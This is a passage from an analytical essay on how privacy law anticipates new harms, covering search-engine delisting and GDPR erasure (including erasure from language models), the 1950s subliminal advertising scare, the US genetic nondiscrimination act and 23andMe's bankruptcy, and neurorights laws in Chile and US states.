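Google's published examples give some idea of how its reviewers decide. The reviewers removed a link to a 2003 news article about a Croatian family's living conditions. They kept links to four articles about a Belgian who had received a seven-year sentence for rape and sexual abuse, and asked for more information about a fifth. Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* explains that someone whose request fails can ask a data protection authority to review it, and that Google's policy is to notify the website owner, where possible, when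 it removes a link. The removal rate suggests that Google weighs requests, but outsiders cannot tell from it whether the company keeps the right links.

### Article 17 and its territorial reach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, replaced the directive and put the right in a statute. Its Article 17 bears the title "Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')" and covers any controller, not only search engines. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, lists six grounds for a request in the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026):

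- The controller no longer needs the data for its original purpose.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal ground.
- The person successfully objects to the processing, or objects to direct marketing.
- The controller has processed the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a minor on the basis of consent.

A controller can refuse to erase data it needs for freedom of expression and information, a legal obligation or public task, public health, or legal claims. It can also refuse if erasure would make archiving, research or statistical work impossible or seriously impair it. Free expression is therefore an explicit exception in the statute, although it was not explicit in the Court's reasoning.

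During 2025, 32 authorities questioned organisations about how they handle erasure, and 764 organisations replied. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) judged their overall compliance "average". Some misused the exceptions, and others anonymised data badly instead of deleting it. Many struggled to delete data from backups, which is far simpler than deleting it from a language model.

The regulation did not settle where a search engine must remove links. Search Engine Land's *Law and reputation firms generate 21% of Right to Be Forgotten delistings* recounts that France's regulator, the CNIL, told Google in 2015 to remove them from its search services worldwide, and that Google appealed. In *Google v CNIL*, decided on 24 September 2019, the Court held that EU law requires a search engine to remove links from its versions for all member states, but not from every version in the world.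 The search engine must also prevent, or at least seriously discourage, European users from reaching the links through a foreign version. The Court added that EU law does not forbid a national authority from ordering worldwide removal after weighing the rights involved. For most people the protection therefore stops at Europe's borders, so an American border guard could still find links that are hidden from a European employer.

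### Facts that a language model has absorbed

A search engine can stop showing a link because the link is a separate entry in an index, but a language model has no such entry for a person. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters to fit the training text, and some facts about people end up encoded across those parameters. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the research and regulators' guidance and finds that many of the GDPR's requirements on correction and erasure cannot yet be met technically in such models.

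A company that receives a request must first find out what its model holds about the person. Searching the training data is not enough, because models fail to retain much of it and also produce statements it never contained. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, proposed a test for individuals. It compares the probability a model assigns to a true statement about someone with the probabilities it assigns to false alternatives, over several wordings. In tests on 200 people and 15 models, Staufer found that larger models memorise more, and that models memorise more about people who appear more often on the web. The CNIL, by contrast, says in its guidance that controllers generally cannot identify a particular person within a model today. Grasshoff and colleagues warn that companies could use this position as a loophole to refuse requests.

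The surest way to remove a fact is to delete it from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. Some legal scholars think Article 17 entitles people to demand this. The CNIL thinks a company may in principle refuse because of the very high cost.

Methods that need less computation, known as machine unlearning, try to remove the influence of chosen data from a finished model. Article 17 was a major reason researchers began developing them, according to *UCD* (2025), which proposes one such method. Exact methods guarantee that the model behaves as if it had never seen the data, while approximate ones only suppress the data's influence and may leave traces. Nobody has a standard way to check whether unlearning worked, and current tests do not settle the question, according to *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025). Unlearning can also make a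 model less accurate, and it can expose the person it should protect, because an attacker who compares the model before and after may be able to reconstruct the removed data.

Companies can instead filter what a model is asked or what it answers. Grasshoff and colleagues see little role for filters except as an emergency measure, because the data stay in the model and users have found ways around the filters. Yet Costeja's remedy worked in much the same way, since the notices stayed online and Google stopped showing them in searches for his name. A court that cared mainly about what strangers can easily find might accept a good filter on a chatbot that one company runs. That filter would not affect copies of the model that other companies have downloaded and adapted, which may contain the same facts. The person concerned will often not know that these copies exist or whom to contact about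 them.

### Facts that a language model has invented

When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill a third and was serving 21 years in prison (Fortune, 2025). None of this had happened, though the answer included details that resembled his real life. In March 2025 noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, complained to Norway's regulator on his behalf, citing the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate (noyb, 2025). It had already filed a complaint in Austria in April 2024 about false information from ChatGPT (Fortune, 2024).

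Unlike Costeja, who had wanted to hide something true, Holmen wanted to remove a claim that no source had ever published, so there was no page to take down. After an update, ChatGPT began to search the web and stopped calling Holmen a murderer, but noyb maintained that the false information was still in the system, as Dawn (2025) reported from the news agency AFP. It is hard to confirm or rule out noyb's claim. The technology site The Decoder could not get ChatGPT or four other models to repeat the accusation, and a model may generate a false sentence once without storing it in any ordinary sense.

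The complaint has since passed to Ireland's regulator, which was still handling it in October 2026. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, raises the more basic question of whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. If a statement is not, the GDPR gives no right to correct or erase it. That would be an odd result for Holmen, whose name was attached to the accusation. The consultant Dubiniecki, in *ChatGPT, forget about me*, finds no clear consensus among regulators and technical experts on what the right covers in a chatbot.

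Regulators have not yet produced a decision that answers these questions. Italy's authority came closest. It fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT in November 2024, and the breaches it found included one of the accuracy principle, according to Chiara (2025). The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the order at OpenAI's request on 18 March 2026. The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged infringements, as the law firm ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) summarizes the record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". Holmen has a formal right, but almost nineteen months after his complaint he still had no ruling on what it requires.

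### An old rule applied to a new actor

In legal terms, the Court in *Google Spain* applied an old rule to a new actor. It relied on a nearly twenty-year-old directive for the duties to keep data relevant and erase irrelevant data, and interpreted those duties in light of the Charter. Even Jääskinen, who opposed the result, accepted that a ruling for Costeja would define the scope of existing rights rather than create new ones.

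The ruling still gave people a protection that was new to them. In 2009 Costeja could not make the newspaper remove a lawful page, and it was unclear whether he could make Google do anything. The Commission, which was then preparing to propose a right to be forgotten, later told the Court that the directive gave nobody a right to erasure merely because they wanted to be forgotten. The Court did not quite contradict this, since its test was relevance rather than the person's wishes. But it held that true information could become irrelevant over time, and that people did not have to prove harm. Those two holdings turned a general rule about record-keeping into a remedy that people could use against a search engine, four years before Article 17 applied.

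## Two laws that came before the harm: subliminal advertising and genetic discrimination

Lawmakers sometimes act when hardly anyone has a grievance, as Hesse did with computer records in 1970, and they may then misjudge the danger. In 1957 an American market researcher claimed that he could sell popcorn with messages too brief to notice. Broadcasters and governments restricted the technique, though he had never shown that it worked. In 2008 the United States banned genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers, although only about three federal cases had ever concerned such discrimination.

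### James Vicary's invisible messages

In September 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher in New York, announced that he had built a machine that could flash advertisements during a film without the audience noticing. He said he had tested it for six weeks at a cinema in Fort Lee, New Jersey, where every five seconds it flashed a message for about a three-thousandth of a second, telling people to eat popcorn or drink Coca-Cola. According to Elliston, in *The Subliminal Scares*, Vicary claimed that popcorn sales rose by 58% and cola sales by 18%, but he produced few details or records of the experiment.

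Many Americans had just read Vance Packard's *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), which described how advertisers used psychological research to influence customers without their realising it. Vicary was one of the researchers it profiled. Subliminal advertising, which aims below the threshold of awareness, seemed to go further. People can ignore or argue with an advertisement they notice, but not with one they don't know they have received. The critics were defending an interest in being able to accept or refuse influence, which no American statute named.

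The first responses came within weeks. In October 1957 William Dawson, a Republican congressman from Utah, asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American broadcasters, to investigate the technique because he feared a totalitarian government could use it for propaganda. The FCC issued a notice that only urged caution. In November the broadcasters' trade association asked its 300 member stations not to use subliminal messages while it reviewed the matter. In its memo, the association pointed out that viewers could not consciously accept or reject such messages, and warned that the technique could frighten the public and damage advertisers' credibility. The stations therefore had a commercial reason to hold back whether or not the messages worked.

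Vicary took his machine to Washington in January 1958 and flashed "Eat Popcorn" during a film for members of Congress and the FCC's chairman. Senator Charles Potter of Michigan said, "I think I want a hot dog." Vicary now wanted to calm people, so he called his invention "a very weak persuader" and promised to insist that stations warn their viewers. He also said he would go to the Supreme Court if anyone tried to ban it. Members of Congress introduced bills to ban it, but none passed.

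The public was less worried than its representatives. Elliston describes a May 1958 survey by the Yale researcher Ralph Haber, in which about 42% of people had heard of subliminal advertising. They were evenly divided over whether it was ethical, and 69% said they would watch a programme even if they knew it contained such messages.

### Failed tests and an admission

*First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages*, a law review note from 1982–83, lists several similar experiments by broadcasters. To test whether people could perceive a subliminal message, the BBC broadcast a four-word news item and asked viewers to identify it. Only 20 of the 430 who replied got it right. Other experiments tested whether people would obey a message. In 1958 Canadian television flashed a message 352 times in half an hour, telling viewers to telephone, but calls did not increase. The same year, two researchers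 at Indiana University superimposed "Watch Frank Edwards" on a nightly film to keep people watching for the programme that followed, and found no sign that it had any effect.

In 1962 Vicary admitted that he had faked the study, according to Scientific American's *A Short History of the Rise, Fall and Rise of Subliminal Messaging*. In an interview with the trade paper *Advertising Age*, he said only that he had collected just enough data to file for a patent, too little to mean anything, and that his company should not have used them for publicity. On either account, nobody had good evidence that the Fort Lee messages sold popcorn.

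The belief persisted for decades after the admission. The law review note opens with the claim that subliminal persuasion "is ubiquitous", and it relies heavily on the writer Wilson Bryan Key, who claimed to find the word "sex" hidden in the portraits of political candidates. It also repeats the Fort Lee story, and its history of the technique does not mention that Vicary had withdrawn that story. Someone who surveyed the literature in 1983 would have found plenty of books and articles expressing concern, but many of them depended on the same few people. A forecaster who counted each one as separate evidence would have become more confident without good reason.

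### Rules that did not depend on the technique working

British advertisers and legislators acted more firmly than Congress. In 1958, the professional body for advertising agencies forbade its members to use subliminal messages. After Vicary's admission, Parliament passed the Television Act 1964, which required the authority that ran commercial television to keep out of its programmes any technique for influencing people without their being fully aware of it. The Communications Act 2003 still applies a similar ban to television and radio.

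The FCC in the United States returned to subliminal advertising because of an advertisement for a game called Husker-Du, which several stations showed before Christmas 1973. The words "Get it" flashed on screen too briefly for viewers to notice. The company blamed "an exuberant but misguided young man" at the production house and withdrew the advertisement. In January 1974 the FCC declared subliminal broadcasts "contrary to the public interest" because they were intended to deceive, "whether effective or not".

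With that reasoning, the FCC no longer needed to decide whether Vicary had been right. People may object to a stranger secretly trying to influence them even if he fails, much as they may object to attempted fraud. This argument is reasonable, and the European Union has since included subliminal techniques among the practices that its AI Act restricts. But the FCC's statement covered only broadcasters, so it did not apply to Hal Becker, a businessman in the law review note who charged shops $4,800 a year for a device that mixed "I am honest. I will not steal" into their background music. As a policy on broadcasting licences, it also gave viewers no claim of their own to compensation.

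The rules did little harm because advertisers gave up a method that did not sell anything. But they may have drawn attention to the wrong problem. Packard had written mainly about visible advertisements that researchers designed around people's anxieties and habits. Firms were already using these, and the laws against subliminal messages did not restrict those advertisements.

### What later experiments found

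Psychologists have since shown that people can react to images they do not consciously see. In a 1992 study listed in Scientific American's timeline, participants looked at photographs of a person doing ordinary things, each followed by a very brief flash of a pleasant or unpleasant image. Those shown the unpleasant images thought worse of the person. Brain scans also show responses to subliminal stimuli, but a change in brain activity does not mean that someone will buy anything.

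The evidence on buying is much weaker. In an earlier study, researchers flashed "Hershey's Chocolate" on slides during a lecture and found no effect on whether students bought the company's products over the next ten days. A 2006 experiment came closer to Vicary's claim. Participants who were briefly shown the Lipton Ice brand were more likely to choose it as a drink, but only if they were already thirsty. They also chose in a laboratory soon after the flashes, when a small effect was most likely to show.

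These results support only the limited claim that a subliminal message can sometimes nudge a person towards one way of satisfying a desire they already have. They do not support the claim that such messages raised popcorn sales to an ordinary audience by 58%, or Dawson's fear of a population under secret control.

The 1957 warnings were therefore a false alarm about the technique, although the interest behind them was real. A forecaster should check that a technique works before predicting that anyone will profit from it, and here the check was not difficult. Vicary was selling the machine, and his figures came with no published comparison of similar audiences with and without the messages. Predicting that within five years an independent test would find a 10% rise in sales would have forced a forecaster to consider whether the technique worked, and the prediction would have failed.

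### How Congress came to ban genetic discrimination

The fear of genetic discrimination had a better scientific basis. In 1990 researchers began the Human Genome Project, a thirteen-year effort to read the complete sequence of human DNA. Doctors could already test for some inherited conditions and expected to test for many more. A woman who learned she carried a mutation linked to breast cancer could take precautions, but her insurer might want to drop her, or her employer might decide she would become expensive.

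Some laws already restricted genetic discrimination, and *Preempting Discrimination* (Roberts, 2010) describes the gaps they left. A 1996 federal law stopped group health insurers from charging one member more because of genetic information, but it let them raise the price for the whole group, and it did not protect people who bought their own policies. The Americans with Disabilities Act might have covered a healthy worker whom an employer treated as disabled, but the Supreme Court had interpreted that provision narrowly. By January 2008, 48 states had laws on the use of genetic information in health insurance and 34 had laws on its use in employment, but state insurance laws could not reach the many employers who paid for their workers' care directly. These are gaps of the kind described earlier, where rules exist but do not cover every person or practice.

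Louise Slaughter, a congresswoman with a degree in microbiology, introduced a bill on genetic information and health insurance in 1995. Members of Congress introduced more than two dozen bills on the subject before one passed. Business groups feared lawsuits, and supporters blamed House Republican leaders for keeping the bills from a vote. After Democrats won control of the House, it passed Slaughter's latest bill 420–3 in 2007. Senator Tom Coburn then held it up because he thought people might sue the same employer twice, once over insurance and once over employment. His colleagues added a "firewall" between the insurance and employment parts of the bill, and the final votes were 95–0 in the Senate and 414–1 in the House. President Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) on 21 May 2008.

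GINA forbids health insurers to use genetic information to decide whom to cover or what to charge, and forbids employers to use it when they hire, fire or promote people. Genetic information includes a person's own genetic tests, relatives' tests and relatives' illnesses, because an employer could learn much the same from a sister's breast cancer as from a laboratory report. Insurers and most employers may not ask for this information, with exceptions such as voluntary wellness programmes. Workers can sue employers for damages after filing a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

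### The first pre-emptive discrimination law

Roberts argues that GINA was the first pre-emptive antidiscrimination statute in American history. The four main federal laws against discrimination at work before it covered race, sex, religion, age and disability, among other things. Each was passed after employers had long excluded the people it protected. There had been little genetic discrimination before GINA, and both sides in Congress knew this.

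Roberts found three federal cases. The Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California had tested the blood and urine of prospective employees for syphilis, pregnancy and sickle cell trait without telling them. The Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway had secretly tested workers who complained of wrist injuries for a genetic tendency to develop them. Each employer settled for $2.2 million. The third case involved Terri Sergeant, an office manager who lost her job after doctors diagnosed her with a genetic lung disorder. Nobody had brought an employment case under any of the state laws.

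Opponents called the bill "a remedy in search of a problem". Slaughter replied that Congress should not wait for hundreds or thousands of people to suffer first. Some supporters added that discrimination might be common but hidden, since employers rarely explain why they rejected someone. Roberts objected that people who do not know an employer has discriminated against them cannot sue under a new law either. That is true of secret decisions, but GINA's ban on asking for information solves part of the problem, because a worker usually knows when her employer has asked about her mother's health.

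Whether the law came first depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Congress noted in its findings that Indiana had passed a law in 1907 for sterilising people with supposed genetic defects, and that states in the 1970s had made Black Americans take tests for sickle cell anaemia. Governments had been misusing ideas about heredity for a century. Congress anticipated the narrower harm of insurers and employers using modern tests against healthy people. The same question arose over whether Nazi population records counted as the first abuse behind German data protection.

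Congress also wanted to protect medical research. In surveys presented to legislators, more than 90% of Americans worried that someone could use their genetic test results against them. About a third of women offered a test related to breast cancer had declined it, citing concerns about discrimination. People who avoided tests could miss early treatment, and scientists could struggle to find enough volunteers for their studies. Fear of discrimination could hinder research even if insurers didn't intend to discriminate. Roberts cautions that some people may have had other reasons for avoiding tests, such as not wanting to know the results.

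The fear had some basis. In a 2008 exercise by researchers at Georgetown University, underwriters made 92 decisions about imaginary applicants, and in seven they would have refused cover, charged more or excluded a condition because of a genetic test. That is far from universal discrimination, but it would be enough to put off a cautious patient.

Supporters also argued that it is unfair to penalise people for genes they did not choose. Critics replied that people do not choose many other causes of illness, such as exposures before birth, and asked why genes should get special treatment. Legislators have since faced a similar objection to separate laws for neural data.

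Acting early also had a legal disadvantage. The Supreme Court has held that Congress can make states pay damages for discrimination only if it has identified a pattern of unconstitutional conduct by states. Congress had almost no such record when it passed GINA, so Roberts thinks state employees may be unable to recover damages under it. A legislature that wants to prevent a harm may therefore be unable to use its strongest remedies until the harm has happened.

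### The record of claims

About 80 people filed complaints with the EEOC in the first five months after GINA's employment rules took effect in November 2009, according to *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act as an Antidiscrimination Law* (Roberts, 2011). Most accused employers of improperly obtaining or releasing genetic information. In one widely reported complaint, Pamela Fink said her employer had fired her after she had a preventive double mastectomy.

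Areheart and Roberts (2019), in *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy*, reviewed 184 federal decisions on GINA claims over the ten years up to June 2018. They found only 48 separate cases with a plausible claim, and none in which a worker alleged discrimination based on the results of a genetic test. Many plaintiffs misunderstood the statute. Some sued over an illness they already had, which GINA does not cover, or over their race.

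In the best-known victory under GINA, Atlas Logistics took cheek swabs from employees in Georgia to identify by DNA who had been defecating in a warehouse it ran. A jury awarded the workers $2.2 million in 2015 because the company had no right to request their genetic information. Congress had banned such requests partly to make discrimination harder. Areheart and Roberts conclude that GINA has been more useful as a privacy law than as a discrimination law, since most of the successful claims concerned requests for information.

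The EEOC has also received few charges of genetic discrimination. Its *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act (GINA) Charge Data* (2021) shows that people filed 238 charges with a GINA claim in fiscal 2016, between 206 and 220 in each of the next three years, and 440 in 2020, when they made up 0.65% of all charges. The agency closed 263 GINA charges in 2020 and found no reasonable cause to continue in 54% of them. About 31% ended in a settlement or another outcome that favoured the worker or supported the complaint.

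Few of these disputes reach court. Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Bias Law Has Worked Perfectly, or Maybe Not at All* (2020) counted 12 GINA suits filed by the EEOC up to January 2020, and none since 2017. In fiscal 2024, 1.8% of the agency's 111 new suits, or two, included a GINA claim, according to Resourceful Finance Pro's *EEOC Recovered Nearly $700M, Prevailed in 97% of Cases in FY 2024*. The EEOC's *Office of General Counsel Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* lists 94 new suits and 120 resolved ones, none under GINA.

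### Why few cases prove little

Roberts foresaw this difficulty in 2010. If genetic discrimination never became common, she wrote, we might never know whether GINA had been a great success or completely unnecessary. Employers may have obeyed the law, or they may never have wanted genetic information. They may also be using it without getting caught, because workers do not know about GINA or cannot prove what a manager was thinking.

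The record before 2008 suggests there was little genetic discrimination for GINA to prevent. Courts had seen hardly any cases, even in states that had outlawed the practice years earlier, so a federal ban could not have reduced the number much. The effect of GINA's health insurance rules is even harder to judge after the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which stopped insurers from refusing sick people or charging them more. Predictions of future illness then became much less useful to insurers, so low numbers of cases after that may owe more to the Affordable Care Act than to GINA.

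GINA's other aim, to reduce fear, is easier to check because surveys can measure it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA)* (2015) cites a 2010 survey in which 71% of Americans were concerned about the storage of their genetic information and who could see it. Areheart and Roberts concede that the law may have failed to ease anxiety about medical tests. They also cite a 2018 study in which 13% of patients declined genetic testing because of concerns about privacy and discrimination. That is lower than the third who had declined the breast cancer test, but the two studies covered different patients and different tests, so the difference does not show that GINA helped.

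GINA does not cover life insurance, disability insurance, insurance for long-term care, lenders, landlords, schools or employers with fewer than 15 workers. Life insurance offers a rough comparison with health insurance. If life insurers use genetic information while health insurers do not, the law may be holding the health insurers back, although life insurers also have more to lose from a customer who knows that she will probably die young. In 2004, before GINA passed, Phil Hardt, who had Huntington's disease, told a federal advisory committee that his daughter would have to test negative for it before she could get life insurance. Congress left this documented use of genetic information lawful while banning uses that were mostly hypothetical. Areheart and Roberts think that a broader bill would not have had enough support. Some states have gone further, and in 2020 Florida barred life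 insurers from using genetic test results to refuse cover or set premiums.

### The 23andMe bankruptcy

The California company 23andMe began selling genetic tests to the public in November 2007. Customers mailed in a saliva sample and received information about their ancestry and some of their health risks. When the company filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025, it had about 15 million customers, and their data were among its most valuable remaining assets.

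23andMe's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal data in a sale or bankruptcy. Federal health privacy rules generally did not apply, because the company was neither a healthcare provider nor an insurer. California's attorney general advised people to delete their data, and in June the company's interim chief executive told a congressional committee that about 1.9 million customers had asked to do so. Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia sued to stop the company from selling the data without each customer's express consent. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a $256 million bid. After another round of bidding, the court approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, one of 23andMe's founders. TTAM promised to keep the existing privacy policy and to let customers delete their data.

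GINA had almost no bearing on the sale. It barred employers from buying the data to screen their staff and health insurers from using the data to set premiums, but it has no rules about who may own or sell a collection of genetic data. A drug company wants such data to develop medicines, and it can profit from the data without treating any customer worse than another.

The sale is only modest evidence of exploitation, because the buyer accepted the old terms. A clearer example came in 2023, when hackers used stolen passwords to get information about roughly 6.9 million 23andMe customers. They then offered lists of people with Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry for sale. The people on those lists had reason to fear persecution or harassment, which had little to do with their jobs, insurance or risk of disease.

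Whether Congress protected the right interest depends on how one describes that interest. If it is having some say over what others do with one's genetic information, legislators were right that it needed protection but covered only two of the groups that might threaten it. If it is keeping a job and health insurance despite a bad test result, the customers of 2025 were mostly worried about something else. The broader description makes the legislators look more far-sighted, so a forecaster who wants an honest score should choose a description before knowing the outcome.

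Legislators chose to regulate employers and health insurers because Americans in the 1990s could lose their medical care through either. They thought more about who might refuse a person something because of a test than about the companies that would keep the results. A forecaster should not assume that the most feared actor will be the one to exploit an interest, or will do so in the expected way. It helps to list everyone who will hold the information, how each earns money, and what happens to the information if one fails. 23andMe could have been on such a list, since it had been selling tests for five months when the Senate voted on GINA.

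## Brain data and the right to neural privacy

Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity in October 2021, when few people owned a device that could record it. Four American states have since passed laws on neural data, meaning information recorded from the brain or nervous system. These laws protect people's interest in keeping their thoughts, moods and intentions to themselves. Like the sponsors of GINA, the legislators acted on a forecast, in this case from neuroscientists and ethicists who predicted that companies would record brain signals to learn what people think and feel.

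### What devices can read from the nervous system

Consumer electroencephalography (EEG) headsets use sensors on the scalp to pick up the combined electrical activity of many brain cells. People buy them to track their sleep, relax or play games. The Insight, a headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv, estimates how excited, relaxed or stressed its wearer is and recognises a few mental commands such as "push" or "rotate" (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, *Neuroderechos en Chile*, 2026). Some employers and schools have used EEG headbands to monitor attention, according to *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

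Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write in *Mental privacy* that scalp devices allow further inferences, including about inner speech, emotion and sexual orientation. Their list calls for some caution, partly because Yuste co-founded the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for new rights. An experiment can also tell groups of volunteers apart better than chance without reliably classifying any one customer.

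Implants read more because their electrodes sit on or in the brain. Huxiu describes one that University of California researchers used to turn a paralysed patient's attempts to speak into words, at 78 a minute. The patient had to try to say each sentence, and the system got about a quarter of the words wrong. Scanners can also recover some language without surgery. In 2023, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin used brain scans to reconstruct the gist of stories that volunteers were hearing or imagining. Each volunteer first spent about 16 hours in the scanner. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and volunteers could defeat their own decoder by thinking about something else.

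*Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026) cites research that explains these limits. A decoder's success depends on the task, calibration to the individual and that person's cooperation. Activity in one brain region seldom points to a single mental process, so inferring a thought from a signal requires knowing how often the same signal appears for other reasons.

A consumer headset therefore cannot follow someone's train of thought, but its maker can store the recordings. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino point out in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* that nobody knows what future software will extract from those recordings. LaCasse reports in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues* that an adviser at Britain's data protection regulator said in October 2026 that the latest commercial devices were not yet in wide use.

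### The rights that researchers proposed

In 2017 the ethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno proposed four human rights in *Towards New Human Rights in the Age of Neuroscience and Neurotechnology*:

- Cognitive liberty lets people decide whether to use neurotechnology and refuse its coercive use.
- Mental privacy forbids others to take or share information from a person's brain without consent.
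- Mental integrity forbids others to alter a person's neural activity in a harmful way without consent.
- Psychological continuity forbids others to change a person's sense of identity without consent.

The EU Charter already contained a right to mental integrity, which Ienca and Andorno wanted to extend. They thought the other three rights they proposed were largely missing from human rights law.

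Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, came to the subject through experiments on mice. His team trained mice to lick a water spout when they saw stripes moving in one direction on a screen. The team recorded which neurons fired, then switched off the screen and activated the same neurons with a laser. The mice licked just as they had when the stripes were there. Yuste concluded that researchers would one day be able to do the same to people.

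Later in 2017, Yuste and colleagues published a comment in *Nature* that named four ethical priorities: privacy and consent, agency and identity, augmentation, and bias. The campaign later turned these into five rights, which *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights* (Spichak, 2025) lists as mental privacy, mental identity, free will, fair access to mental augmentation, and protection from bias in neurotechnology's algorithms. Only mental privacy is mainly about reading the brain. Legislators have so far done the most to protect that right, probably because they could adapt data protection law, whereas no existing statute offers a model for protecting free will.

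### Chile's amendment

Guido Girardi, a Chilean senator and physician, began working with Yuste in 2019. He and four other senators first wanted to add all five rights to the constitution, but legislators struggled to define words such as "mind" and "thought", and the final text was much narrower. Law 21.383, of 25 October 2021, requires scientific and technological development to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also directs the legislature to regulate the use of such technology on people, and especially to protect brain activity and "the information derived from it".

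The amendment passed the Senate with no votes against it, and the lower house approved it by 143 votes to none with one abstention. Belisario and colleagues find this unanimity worrying because they think it hid the lack of any real debate. They also argue that the text gave Congress an instruction rather than creating a new right. Congress has yet to carry out that instruction.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

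Girardi, who had by then left the Senate, bought an Insight headset and chose the free licence, which did not let him export his own recordings from Emotiv's cloud. José Muñoz, who contributed to a brief on Girardi's side, writes in The Transmitter essay *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) that the company kept the data even after a user closed the account, and that its privacy policy allowed it to share them with third parties for purposes Girardi had never specifically approved. Girardi asked the courts to make Emotiv delete the data and change its policy, and to stop sales in Chile until it did.

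Emotiv answered that he had expressly consented, could withdraw his consent, and had shown no actual harm. It said the data it kept for research were anonymous, so Chilean law treated them as statistics, not personal data. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues doubt that the data were anonymous. They think the company had only replaced names with codes, and that it never explained how this would stop someone from identifying the user again.

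On 9 August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi, relying on the constitutional rights to physical and mental integrity (article 19, number 1) and to privacy (article 19, number 4). Do, Badillo and colleagues explain in *Privacy and the Rise of "Neurorights" in Latin America* that the judges focused on Emotiv's use of the data for research. Under Chilean rules on research with human subjects, the company needed Girardi's prior consent to that specific purpose, even for anonymised data. The Court ordered Emotiv to delete all the data it held on him. It also told the public health institute and the customs service to ensure that the device and its handling of data complied with Chilean law.

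Both guarantees were in the constitution before 2021, so Belisario and colleagues call the amendment redundant. They think the Court should have decided the case under the 1999 data protection act, which already let people demand the deletion of their data. The strongest reply is that the act would not have applied if the judges had accepted Emotiv's claim of anonymity, and Girardi would have needed some other basis for his case. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* adds that the amendment gives information derived from brain activity a constitutional status that ordinary data law does not.

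The Court probably could have ordered the deletion without the amendment, since it cited two older rights and the rules on research required consent that Emotiv had not obtained. But the judges had the new text in front of them, and they might not have dismissed Emotiv's arguments as readily without it.

The case is also poor evidence that companies were already exploiting brain data. Girardi had helped write the amendment and knew what he was agreeing to, and Belisario and colleagues describe the lawsuit as staged to help a related bill. A Neurorights Foundation survey of user agreements from 30 consumer neurotechnology companies is more informative about ordinary customers. According to Spichak, it found that 29 of the companies' agreements gave them rights that would let them sell customers' data. The survey does not show how many had done so.

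The Court's other instruction had less effect. In 2024 the health institute concluded that the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment, and that it was outside the institute's ordinary jurisdiction. The ruling also dealt with stored recordings but left unclear who should supervise the scores and profiles that software produces from them.

Girardi's allies had introduced a bill in 2020 to settle such questions. Belisario and colleagues thought it unlikely to revive, but Stanford Law School found that a committee of the lower house was still hearing experts on it in April 2026. Doctors have criticised its broad definition of neurotechnology, which could cover established treatments such as deep brain stimulation. The bill would also forbid using brain-computer interfaces on patients who cannot consent, some of whom have no other way to communicate.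 Unlike the bans on subliminal advertising, a badly drafted neurorights law could hurt the people who most need the technology.

### How American states define neural data

Colorado was the first state to add neural data to the sensitive information covered by its privacy act, as Browning (2025) notes in *On the Same Wavelength*. California followed later in 2024 with SB 1223, which gives neural data the same protection as other sensitive personal information, according to the California Senate's *Senate committee overwhelmingly approves landmark Neurorights Act*. Montana and Connecticut passed laws in 2025. The Health Care Blog notes that all four laws differ and that there is no agreement even on what neural data are.

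State laws differ in which devices they cover because they define neural data differently. Connecticut protects only data from the central nervous system (the brain and spinal cord), so its law covers an EEG headset but not a wristband that measures nerve signals on their way to the hand. California, Colorado and Montana include the peripheral nerves, so their laws can cover both. None of the four definitions covers a webcam whose software guesses whether someone is bored. California expressly excludes anything inferred from non-neural information, and Montana excludes the physical effects of neural activity, such as breathing rate and pupil dilation.

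Colorado's law is also limited to neural data that a company uses or intends to use to identify someone. Supporters of neural privacy want to protect information about mood, but a firm that recorded brain signals to judge a customer's mood could argue that the law did not apply because it already knew the customer's name from the account.

California took a different approach for workplaces. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools to collect workers' neural data or to recognise, infer or predict their emotional states. Its text, which GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces, sets no limit on the kind of data behind an emotional inference, so the ban covers inferences from webcam footage as well as from headset data. It takes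 effect on 1 January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *California Passes AB 1883 Targeting AI Workplace Surveillance* (2026). The penalty is at most $500 per violation, and some aviation and defence work is exempt.

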